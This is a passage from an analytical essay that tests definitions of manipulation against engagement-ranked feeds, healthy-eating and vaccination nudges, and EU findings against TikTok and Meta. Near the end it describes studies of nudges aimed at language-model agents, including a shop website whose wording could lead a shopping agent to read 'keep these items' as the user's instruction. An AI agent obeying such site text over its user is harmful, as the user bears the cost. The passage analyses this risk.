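A feed, the stream of posts or videos that an app selects for each user, can keep people using the app just by choosing what comes next, whereas companion apps try to do so with words. Many platforms rank posts by engagement, putting first whatever they predict the user will click on, reply to or keep watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a post for at least two minutes.

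A feed can raise engagement by finding what people like or by changing them so that they watch more. These are hard to distinguish under several definitions of manipulation.

### Two policies with the same reward

Ward and colleagues give an example. A user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and a recommender can infer which from the user's past behaviour. The recommender can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, and skips the rest. The recommender receives a reward of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

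Two policies earn the full reward. The helpful policy shows comedy to people who like comedy and drama to people who like drama. The addictive policy shows everyone the addictive item.

To apply the intent test, we ask whether getting the user to watch is part of the reason for each policy. We compare each with a bad policy that always shows the wrong genre and earns 0. If the user were certain to watch anyway, the bad policy would earn 1, as much as either of the others. The recommender therefore intends the user to watch under either good policy, so we can't use this intention to identify which one is manipulative.

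The incentive test can't distinguish the two policies either, because it depends on the diagram and the reward, which are the same for both. The deception test can't distinguish them because nobody acquires a false belief. The mistake test could if the user watches the addictive item against their own judgement, but the example doesn't specify what the user thinks.

Ward and colleagues also describe a user who is not tempted by addictive content. With this user, the addictive policy earns nothing and the helpful policy still earns 1. Only the addictive policy depends on the user's weakness for such content, which is probably why it seems manipulative. But the user already has this weakness, so it is not an outcome the recommender brings about.

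### Adding a habit

The example covers a single choice, so it leaves out how watching affects the user later. We can extend it, using invented numbers, by having the recommender choose an item in each of several periods. The user watches a helpful item with probability 0.8. They watch an addictive item with probability only 0.6 at first, but seeing it gives them a habit, and from then on they watch everything.

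| Number of periods | Expected views, helpful items throughout | Expected views, addictive item first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Over $n$ periods, the helpful policy earns $0.8n$ and the addictive start earns $0.6 + (n - 1)$, so the addictive start earns more when $n > 2$. A recommender that counts only the next view would never choose the addictive start.

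Suppose the recommender plans for three periods and starts with the addictive item, which gets fewer views in the first period but more later because the user forms a habit. We can test whether the recommender intends the habit by assuming that the user would form it anyway. Starting with the helpful item would then yield $0.8 + 1 + 1 = 2.8$, more than the 2.6 from starting with the addictive item. The recommender prefers the addictive item only because of the habit, so it intends the habit.

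The intent test now separates the two policies, but the verdict depends on how far ahead the recommender plans. Suppose the user watches the addictive item with probability 0.9 from the start. A recommender that counts only the first period shows it because 0.9 is more than 0.8. The user still forms the habit, but as a side effect, because the recommender gains nothing from it and would have shown the same item if the habit had been certain anyway. If the recommender counts three periods instead, the user sees the same first item and forms the same habit, but the verdict changes. Starting with the addictive item earns 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 2.9. Starting with a helpful item would earn 2.8 if it also produced the habit, 2.5 if it had the same 0.9 chance of a first view, and 2.9 if it did both. The helpful item is as good only if it does both, so the recommender intends both the first view and the habit.

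Rankers that predict the next click or reply resemble the short-sighted version. Carroll and colleagues report that many platforms seem to be considering systems that optimise long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. Such systems could have a reason to form habits in users. They add that a company can produce a similar effect without such a system, by repeatedly retraining and adjusting a short-sighted ranker and keeping the versions that make the most money. The process that selects the ranker might then intend users' habits even though the ranker itself would not. Before applying the intent test to a feed, we have to decide whether "the system" includes the company's testing.

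### A tutor with the same numbers

Under the intent test, the tutoring program also counted as a manipulator for teaching its pupil well. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection to proposals that count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Their example is a system that decides the order of mathematics exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

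We can give this tutor the same numbers as the feed. It earns 1 for each exercise a pupil completes. The pupil completes a familiar exercise with probability 0.8 and a harder one, which teaches a new method, with probability 0.6. After seeing the harder exercise, the pupil can complete everything. Over three periods, the tutor starts with the harder exercise and, by the same calculation, intends the pupil to learn the method. The incentive and intent tests therefore have to treat the tutor and the feed alike, so we need some other fact to separate them.

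**Harm.** The example doesn't establish that the habit is bad for the user, so we can't use harm to distinguish it from the method, which is good for the pupil. Once the user watches everything, the recommender gets the same reward for a documentary they will be glad to have seen as for a video they will regret. Whether they end up worse off depends on what it shows them next.

A definition that requires covertness could fail to count the feed as manipulative, because many people know that feeds are designed to keep them scrolling and scroll anyway. If it combines covertness only with incentive and intent, it could also wrongly count the tutor as manipulative, because a ten-year-old may have no idea why one exercise follows another. Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say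 yes.

Someone could ask a recommender to get them into the habit of watching mathematics videos. The recommender might use the same methods as an addictive feed, but the request makes it much harder to call the result manipulation, so consent can excuse an influence. However, an influence is not manipulative merely because it lacks consent, since pupils rarely choose their school's software and that alone does not make the software manipulative.

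Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems wrong for feeds, because a user who understands and dislikes the feed but keeps scrolling is not under any threat. The mistake test describes this user better, since they are acting against their own judgement. It also excludes the tutor, because learning a correct method isn't a mistake.

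But the user's judgement can change along with the habit. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users how much time they want to spend on the app next month, and ask later whether they approve of how they have changed. Suppose a user wants to spend 20 minutes a day, ends up spending an hour, and says they are happy with that. The feed's influence is bad by their original judgement but acceptable by their present one, which may itself be a result of the habit.

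### What "no recommender" would mean

The baseline test compares users with what they would have been like without the system, which avoids questions about motives and consent. But for a feed, it isn't clear what "without the system" means. Carroll and colleagues list several possibilities: random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all.

In an invented case, a user spends 60 minutes a day scrolling, and we tolerate a shift of up to 15 minutes.

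| Baseline | Minutes a day in the baseline | Shift | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 50 | 10 | No |
| Random posts | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| A competitor's feed | 65 | 5 | No |
| No platform | 0 | 60 | Yes |

The user and the feed are the same in every row. A definition that compares the feed with a competitor's would classify none of the industry's feeds as manipulative if all were equally habit-forming. A definition that compares it with using no platform would classify any app that people use for more than 15 minutes a day as manipulative, including the mathematics tutor.

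Researchers usually compare an engagement-based feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. This comparison is practical because Twitter lets users switch to a chronological feed. But the algorithm also influences what appears in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and that users may learn to write the kind of posts it promotes. If posts in both feeds have become angrier as a result, comparing the feeds will understate the algorithm's effect.

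### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one for 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without seeing which feed each came from.

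The engagement-based feed selected posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading its political posts, people felt worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. The table gives some other differences, also in standard deviations.

| Engagement-based feed compared with the chronological one | All posts | Political posts only |
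|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row matters most for the mistake test. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, yet participants wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. We would expect this if people sometimes engage with posts against their own judgement. It isn't proof, because the study did not record whether participants engaged with the particular posts they said they didn't want. People can also be wrong about what they want, or give the answer that sounds better.

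A feed that follows users' stated wishes could have their full consent and still give them a distorted picture of their political opponents. The researchers picked the ten posts each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that user had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same.

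Milli and colleagues note that many people suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading users down "rabbit holes" towards extreme content, but later research found that users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an experiment on about two million Twitter users, which found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones but found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

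All this evidence is about what feeds show and how people react at the time, but the baseline test also requires evidence about how people change.

### Experiments that change the feed

The evidence for lasting change is weaker. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main experiments. Guess and colleagues (2023) found that moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) switched users of X (formerly Twitter) between its two feeds and found mixed effects on political opinions but none on how people felt about the two parties. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect when they pushed hostile political posts further down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other had shrunk by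 about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test around the 2024 US presidential election. They had 9,386 people install a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. It left a control group's feeds alone and gave everyone else one of five alternatives:

- moving compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up the feed
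- doing the same while also moving insults and outrage down
- replacing some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing some political posts with ones likely to interest both sides
- adding news from credible sources across the political spectrum

On average, the alternatives reduced the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 points. For comparison, the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades. Only two alternatives had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually: one moved constructive posts up and outrage down, and the other added news. The researchers found no effect on well-being, political knowledge or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

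These results show that a different feed can make people slightly less hostile, but not that the usual feed had made them more hostile. How the baseline test classifies the usual feed depends on which feed we choose as the baseline. If we choose the chronological feed, as Guess and Gauthier did, the usual feed seems to cause little or no shift in polarisation. If we choose one of Stray's alternatives, there is a small shift, which the test would count as manipulation with a tolerance of 1 point but not with a tolerance of 2.

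The alternatives had different effects on the time people spent on each platform.

| Platform | Change in active use, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 |
| Reddit | −0.20 |
| X | +0.32 |

People used X slightly more when its ranking was changed, at least on desktop computers. If the original ranking had been maximising time on the site, we would expect the change to reduce that time. We therefore can't assume that everything a commercial feed does to its users increases engagement. If a less divisive feed holds users' attention just as well, their hostility may be a side effect of the usual feed rather than necessary for engagement.

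Four of Stray's five alternative feeds were meant to reduce polarisation, so their designers did intend to change people. If we apply the intent test to the designers, these feeds are more likely to count as manipulative than a feed that makes users hostile by accident. The ranking software itself doesn't meet the incentive test, because it chose posts by their content and gained nothing when a reader became less hostile.

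Participants had agreed to take part in the research, though they did not know which version of the feed they had. This is better consent than most platforms obtain, but participants had not asked to feel differently about the other party. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed to shift attitudes raise serious ethical questions. They also found that participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. A feed can be better for society and less pleasant for the person using it, so whether a definition that requires harm counts the feed as manipulative may depend on whose harm is considered.

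The result of the mistake test depends on whether people's original hostility was excessive. If it was, the alternative feeds corrected a mistake. But participants also felt cooler towards their own party, and some of them may have judged their party correctly before.

### When nobody intended the effect

So far, we have asked what the recommender or its designers intended, but often a company only uses software to find whatever works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as staying on the platform. It works like the software that picks the web design that produces the most sales.

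Suppose the software tests two notifications, and "New videos today" brings back 5 per cent of users while "Someone is waiting for you" brings back 9 per cent. Nobody is waiting, but the software keeps using the second notification because it brings back more users. Who, if anyone, has manipulated the users?

The encyclopedia lists several possible answers. We could say that manipulation requires no intention, or that it does and so these feeds don't manipulate. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". Klenk argues that the software manipulates because it is indifferent to users' reasons. We could also trace the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

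To see where these answers differ, we can keep the notification the same and change what the company did.

| Condition for manipulation | The team checked the lines carefully but missed this one | The team never checked | A manager chose the line to mislead users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention required | Met | Met | Met |
| Human intention required | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Intention required, except in a looser sense | Met in the looser sense | Met in the looser sense | Met in full |
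| Indifference to reasons | Unclear | Met | Met |
| Designer's intention or negligence | Not met | Met | Met |

The indifference test does not clearly classify the first version. The software chose the line based on its results, but the team's check shows some concern for users' reasons.

Requiring a human intention seems too strict even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but she is plausibly manipulating them. Young children, too, can be manipulative before they can make complicated plans.

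Whether the software meets the intention requirement also depends on how we define intention. The software may intend users to return under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, because it would have no reason to keep the misleading notification if users were certain to return whichever one they received. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention could therefore accept that the software manipulates people, if they count this kind of intention.

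Klenk applies the indifference test to a recommender's "watch next video" option. He counts the option as manipulative if its function is to get people to carry on watching, and not to show them a reason to. The test classifies the addictive policy in Ward's example as manipulative, but also the helpful one, which shows comedy to people who like it and does so only because they will watch it. Klenk's suggested check, however, separates the two, because a recommender designed to show users what they had reason to watch would probably also have offered them comedy, but not the addictive item.

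Negligence is better suited to deciding whom to blame than to deciding what happened to the user. Someone who opens the app because they think a person is waiting for them has been misled whether or not the team checked. A careful review that failed to catch the problem is highly relevant to whether the company should be fined, but if the aim is to protect users, it would be odd to call the notification innocent because of that review. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talking about an AI system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

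### What regulators have found

European law on large platforms is closer to the negligence answer than to any of the others. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, locates the two duties in Articles 34 and 35. A regulator can find a company in breach of them without showing that anyone intended to manipulate users.

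The European Commission has used these duties against feeds three times in 2026. All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them.

In February, the Commission objected to TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos. It said that rewarding users with new content this way could put them into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". "Autopilot" suggests that people stop deliberating, so the Commission's description fits the bypassing test well, although the law does not require a design to meet that test.

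In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and says that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis for this as contestable.

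These remedies would affect the tests differently. Turning off autoplay removes one way of keeping people on the app and may reduce how far they drift from a baseline. The incentive to make the app habit-forming remains, because the ranker still scores higher if users develop a habit. Making recommendations less dependent on engagement weakens that incentive, though users could still form habits as a side effect.

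The November finding concerns TikTok's recommendations more directly. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok shows them, and the Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The worry is that TikTok repeats what the user has already watched, whereas the older claim about YouTube was that users drifted towards extreme politics. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

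A ranker can produce this pattern without intending to make anyone sad. It may have learned only that people who watch one sad video tend to watch another. The user's sadness would then be a side effect, and the intent test would not cover it unless the ranker gained from making the user sadder. Negligence is easier to argue. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but that the Commission thinks the company failed to analyse them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. If that is right, TikTok is more like a team that noticed the problem and left the software running than the team that checked its notifications and missed one.

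## Nudges toward healthy choices

The European Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay by default. Users could turn it back on, but many probably wouldn't bother, so the change would be a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of how options are presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) calls this definition canonical. It excludes bans and large taxes, such as a ban on cake or a large tax on it.

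Nudges toward healthy choices are a hard case because critics object that some of them are manipulative, even though they are often well intended and often benefit the people who receive them.

### Four kinds of nudge

- A canteen prints the calories on its food labels.
- The canteen puts fruit at eye level and cake on a lower shelf.
- A clinic's online form books a flu vaccination unless the patient unticks a box.
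- A surgeon tells a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate, instead of saying that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate.

The label seems the least manipulative because it gives people information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that printing nutritional facts may subtly lead people to choose by health rather than taste. People learn nothing about fruit from the shelf or about vaccines from the ticked box, and a patient learns the same thing from the survival rate as from the mortality rate. Such nudges can still have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a study in which automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49 to 86 per cent.

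The table is based on the assumption that the canteen printed the labels to inform people, and that the manager, the clinic and the surgeon chose their nudges because the nudges work.

| Nudge | Hidden-influence test | Bypassing test | Mistake test | Indifference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie label | Not met | Not met | Not met if health deserves the extra attention | Not met |
| Fruit at eye level | Met if customers could not easily realise that the shelf affects them | Met if they take the fruit without thinking | Not met if they are happy to have fruit | Met |
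| Ticked box | Not met if the tick is easy to see | Met if they leave it out of inertia | Met if they would rather not have the vaccination | Met |
| "90 per cent survival" | Met if the patient could not easily realise that the wording matters | Not met if the patient thinks it over | Depends on what the patient would want on reflection | Met |

If a patient would accept an operation after hearing its survival rate but refuse it after hearing its mortality rate, one of those choices would probably be a mistake. The wording alone doesn't show which. If the patient would want the operation on reflection, but the word "mortality" would have frightened them out of it, the surgeon prevents a mistake by giving the survival rate.

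Hanna's definition, which requires non-rational means that make deliberation worse, would then exclude the surgeon. Renzo's might not, because on his account people can be manipulated into doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and a favourable choice of words is not a reason to have surgery. Dung reports a harsher view from Simkulet, who argues that a doctor who nudges a patient in this way is often "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speaking without concern for the truth. That is close to Klenk's idea of indifference. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

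### Whether some arrangement is unavoidable

Some defenders of nudges reply that the manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either survival or mortality first. Any arrangement will push some people in one direction, so they argue that choosing an arrangement deliberately is not manipulative.

The encyclopedia's counterexample is set in a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, which makes the rival late. Jones had to bump into some passengers, but that does not excuse bumping his rival off the train.

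The reply defeats the argument but does not show that nudges manipulate. Suppose Jones instead uses the crush to push a stranger clear of the closing doors. This bump is just as deliberate, but hardly anyone would object to it. The original bump was wrong because of its purpose and its effect on the rival, so we still have to ask about the purpose and effect of the fruit.

The argument is also weaker for some nudges than for others. Food has to go somewhere, but a form can leave both boxes blank and ask the patient to tick one, so a clinic that ticks a box in advance can't claim that it had no alternative.

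The intent test depends on the influencer's purpose, which the defenders want to set aside. Suppose two canteens have identical shelves with fruit at eye level. One manager put the fruit there to make people eat more of it, and the other did so because that shelf is the only refrigerated one. Only the first manager meets the intent test, although customers in both canteens eat the same amount of fruit. The hidden-influence and bypassing tests treat the two canteens alike if they do not require the influencer to have a purpose.

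### No neutral shelf

If every arrangement influences what people choose, the baseline test has no obvious baseline. In a hypothetical canteen, 40 per cent of customers choose fruit when it is at eye level.

| Baseline | Customers choosing fruit in the baseline | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cake at eye level | 25% | 15 points |
| Food placed at random | 32% | 8 points |
| The canteen next door, which also puts fruit at eye level | 40% | None |

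With a tolerance of 10 points, the shelf is manipulative only if we compare it with the cake shelf. The result also depended on the comparison we chose when we asked what a user would have been like without a recommender.

A baseline of random placement depends on what the canteen sells, even though it looks like the fairest one. If the manager added three more kinds of cake, random placement would put cake at eye level more often, and the shift caused by putting fruit there would probably grow. Compared with random placement, putting cake at eye level also shifts sales, lowering fruit sales by 7 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the canteen would count as manipulating its customers whichever food it put at eye level.

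We could instead compare customers' choices with what they wanted when they walked in. Carroll and colleagues point out that using a person's initial state as the baseline treats any significant change as harmful, although people also change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them. By this standard, a customer who came for cake, saw a ripe mango and preferred it would count as a victim.

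The percentages also don't show that the shelf affects some customers and not others. If the fruit shelf never puts anyone off fruit, then compared with the cake shelf it changes what only 15 in 100 customers eat. Applying the test to one person at a time would classify the shelf as manipulating those 15, but nobody could tell who they were.

### The same default from a clinic and an insurer

Some definitions depend on what the influencer gains. Suppose an AI assistant messages a patient that it has booked them a flu vaccination and will cancel if they ask. The patient doesn't get round to replying and has the vaccination. We can vary what the influencer gains by changing who runs the assistant and keeping the message the same.

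In one version, a clinic runs the assistant, and its reward depends only on getting the appointment details right. In the other, an insurer runs it, and its reward rises with the money the insurer saves, which is more when customers are vaccinated. If inertia bypassed the patient's deliberation, Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies the insurer's assistant as manipulative but not the clinic's. The definition requires the person's response to benefit the agent, and only the insurer's assistant gains from the vaccination.

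Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is unusual in discussions of human manipulators, whose benefit can be hard to identify. It makes sense for an engineer, who would fix the insurer's assistant by changing its reward, but less sense for someone who wants to protect patients, since the patient reads the same message and fails to answer it for the same reason.

The benefit condition does not measure selfishness either. Suppose the clinic gains nothing from vaccinations but wants patients to stay well, so it gives its assistant a reward of 1 for each vaccination. The assistant now benefits from the patient's response, so Kenton's definition classifies it the same way as the insurer's assistant.

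The patient can have the same experience in all these versions, but their beliefs may be true in some and false in others. Many people treat a default as a recommendation. A patient who thinks "they booked this because it's good for me" is right about the clinic but may be wrong about the insurer, much as voters could be right or wrong about Jones's faith when he quoted Scripture. The result of the mistake test can then change too. If the insurer adds "this also saves us money", the patient no longer has the false belief, but the assistant still benefits.

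Kenton's definition does not depend on whether the patient benefits, because Kenton and colleagues would rather know about manipulation even when it helps the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that paternalistic nudges might be beneficial manipulation. One of their examples is organ donation, where registrations are much higher when people have to opt out than when they have to opt in. The example is odd because the main beneficiaries are patients who need organs, not the people nudged. Carroll and colleagues add that even a beneficial nudge might do harm by overriding someone's autonomy.

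Sunstein, Wilkinson, and Nys and Engelen all argue that a nudge can sometimes be justified even if it is manipulative. On this view, we can call the ticked box manipulative without concluding that the clinic should remove it. But a healthier choice is not always better for the person. Dung notes that people who eat more healthily because of a nudge may enjoy their food less, and leaves open when the health benefits outweigh such drawbacks.

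### Telling people about the nudge

Many critics object that nudges seem to work without people noticing. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that they "work best in the dark". If that is right, telling people about a nudge should weaken it.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with a form about end-of-life medical care. Participants said whether they would want each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube. The form came with answers already ticked, chosen at random to favour either comfort or a longer life. The researchers told some participants about the ticks beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing ticked.

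| | Chose comfort after a comfort default | Chose comfort after a life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, with a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form with nothing ticked, for people told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still influenced people who knew about it, but less strongly. The warning also said that other participants had received the opposite ticks, so people who read it had little reason to treat the ticks as advice. The effect may therefore have shrunk partly because people no longer saw the default as a recommendation, rather than because they resisted an influence they had noticed. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were unusually well educated. Their general preference for comfort over a longer life did not depend on the default.

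*Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (2019) reports a similar result for fruit in a real shop. Fruit sales were about the same whether or not the shop told customers in a message that it was trying to help them choose healthily. However, the message did not mention that the shop had moved the fruit.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared when the researchers used only studies that also had a group without a nudge, so the safer conclusion is that disclosure does not seem to weaken nudges. This conclusion applies mainly to defaults, which supplied 88 per cent of the results, and only two of the publications reported field experiments.

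There are exceptions. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) describes an experiment by Gråd and colleagues in which disclosing a default reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. In the other direction, *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose a study from five lengths, with 11 to 13 minutes preselected.

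| Disclosure | Kept the default, first study | Kept the default, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 44.4% |
| Explained the purpose because the law required it | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| Explained the purpose voluntarily | 94.3% | 71.4% |

Voluntary openness seems to have persuaded people to cooperate. Michaelsen calls this kind of message a "double nudge" because it can influence people separately from the default. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, who were asking for their time.

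Michaelsen's more serious objection is that telling people about a nudge does not guarantee that they notice it. In two studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, and almost 60 per cent noticed it with one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a default shifts choices by 20 points among people who haven't noticed it and by 10 points among those who have. The average effect would be 16.7 points without the disclosure and 14 points with it. An experiment comparing the two conditions would show a drop of less than 3 points, even though noticing the default halves its effect.

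If a default still works when people are fully aware of it, it doesn't meet Strudler's condition that an influence works only because the target doesn't know how it works. The hidden-influence test depends instead on whether the target is aware of the influence or could easily become aware of it, not on what would happen if they were. It could therefore classify an obscure default as manipulative but the same default with a clear notice beside it as not manipulative, even if the notice doesn't alter how many choices the default changes.

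The bypassing test may classify the default the same way with or without a notice, because a patient can read the notice, understand it and still leave the box ticked out of inertia. Anyone who thinks this patient has been manipulated can't accept a notice as the remedy. The notice makes the default acceptable only if the objection was to the secrecy and not to the use of inertia.

### How large the effects are

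The baseline test also requires an estimate of how much nudges change behaviour, which researchers sharply dispute. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this when they reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022).

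| | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect | Corrected effect, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The food estimate depends heavily on the method, and even the 0.27 figure has a range of 0 to 0.64. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed the original result in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, which covers more than nudges, reports a corrected average of 0.063, according to the abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers* (2025).

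Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections behind the near-zero averages rely on the assumption that the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91 per cent of the published effects are positive, a symmetric spread around zero implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. They may have done so, but it is also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

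This is a good objection to the claim that nudges never work. Replication Index's own figures are less informative. It calculates that nudges with a positive effect have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44 under the two corrected models, but the positive effects would average 0.4 even if all effects were spread symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless because the studies are too different to combine. One study served canteen customers larger portions and reported a very large effect size of 3.08. Replication Index explains that many customers finished their main course and so had identical scores. This left little variation between customers, and dividing by that variation inflated the effect size. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, it was about 0.8.

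DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two organisations that run nudge trials in the United States. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the 126 trials covered 23 million people and raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in journal studies. With a tolerance of 5 points, the baseline test would classify the average nudge in the journal studies as manipulative, but not the average nudge in the two organisations' trials. The 15-point shift in our canteen would be exceptionally large.

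Dung rejects the view that weak nudges are hardly manipulative, partly because an objection to secrecy does not depend on how well the secret influence works. A nudge with a small average effect can also be decisive for some people. A shift of 1.4 percentage points may mean that the nudge changed the choices of 14 people in every 1,000 and did not affect the rest. Wilkinson's definition, which requires successful influence, could count only those 14 as manipulated.

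### When software sets the nudge

Software can arrange options separately for each person, whereas a canteen has one shelf for everybody. Paunov and colleagues point out that recommendation systems often preselect an option for a user and rarely disclose why. Even users who see the preselection may lack control, because the option that would suit them best might not be on the list.

Suppose some customers of a food-ordering app choose healthier meals when it shows them the calories, and others when it lists salads first. The app tracks this and uses whichever works for each customer. Because the app selects the calorie label for its results and not to inform anyone, the label meets the indifference test, although an identical printed label in the canteen did not. Klenk's suggested check gives a different result, since an app designed to show customers their reasons might well have displayed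 the same label.

Recent experiments have also tested nudges on AI systems. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave language models a pre-filled choice in two games about cooperation. Models followed the default less when the wording gave them permission to use it and more when the wording resembled an instruction. The wording mattered more than which model was playing, and a trivial rewording could make a model that had resisted the default follow it.

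*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that when such nudges influence an AI agent, the consequences fall on the user it is choosing for. If a user asks an agent to buy healthy groceries and the agent leaves in biscuits that the shop's website added to the basket, the nudge targets the agent but the user receives the biscuits. A definition that requires harm to the target would miss this case, as it did the case of paid graders.

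The wording could also make the difference between a nudge and deception. An agent that reads "you may keep these items" on the website has no reason to misunderstand who is speaking, but it might mistake "keep these items" for the user's instruction. The wording meets the deception test if the shop chose it to cause that mistake and the agent would have removed the biscuits had it known the instruction came from the shop.

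## Honest sales talk that presses the buyer

An AI agent contacts a customer to sell a boiler service plan. It begins by saying that it is an AI and works on commission. Everything it says about the plan is true, including that a discount ends on Friday. The customer says no, and the agent asks again after each refusal.

This case does not meet the deception test, because the agent causes no false belief. It does not meet the hidden-influence test either, because the customer knows who is asking, the agent's goal and what it stands to gain. It does meet the incentive and intent tests, as would a pitch from any seller on commission. The same words would meet neither of these two tests if the company paid a flat fee and the agent asked again only because its script required it.

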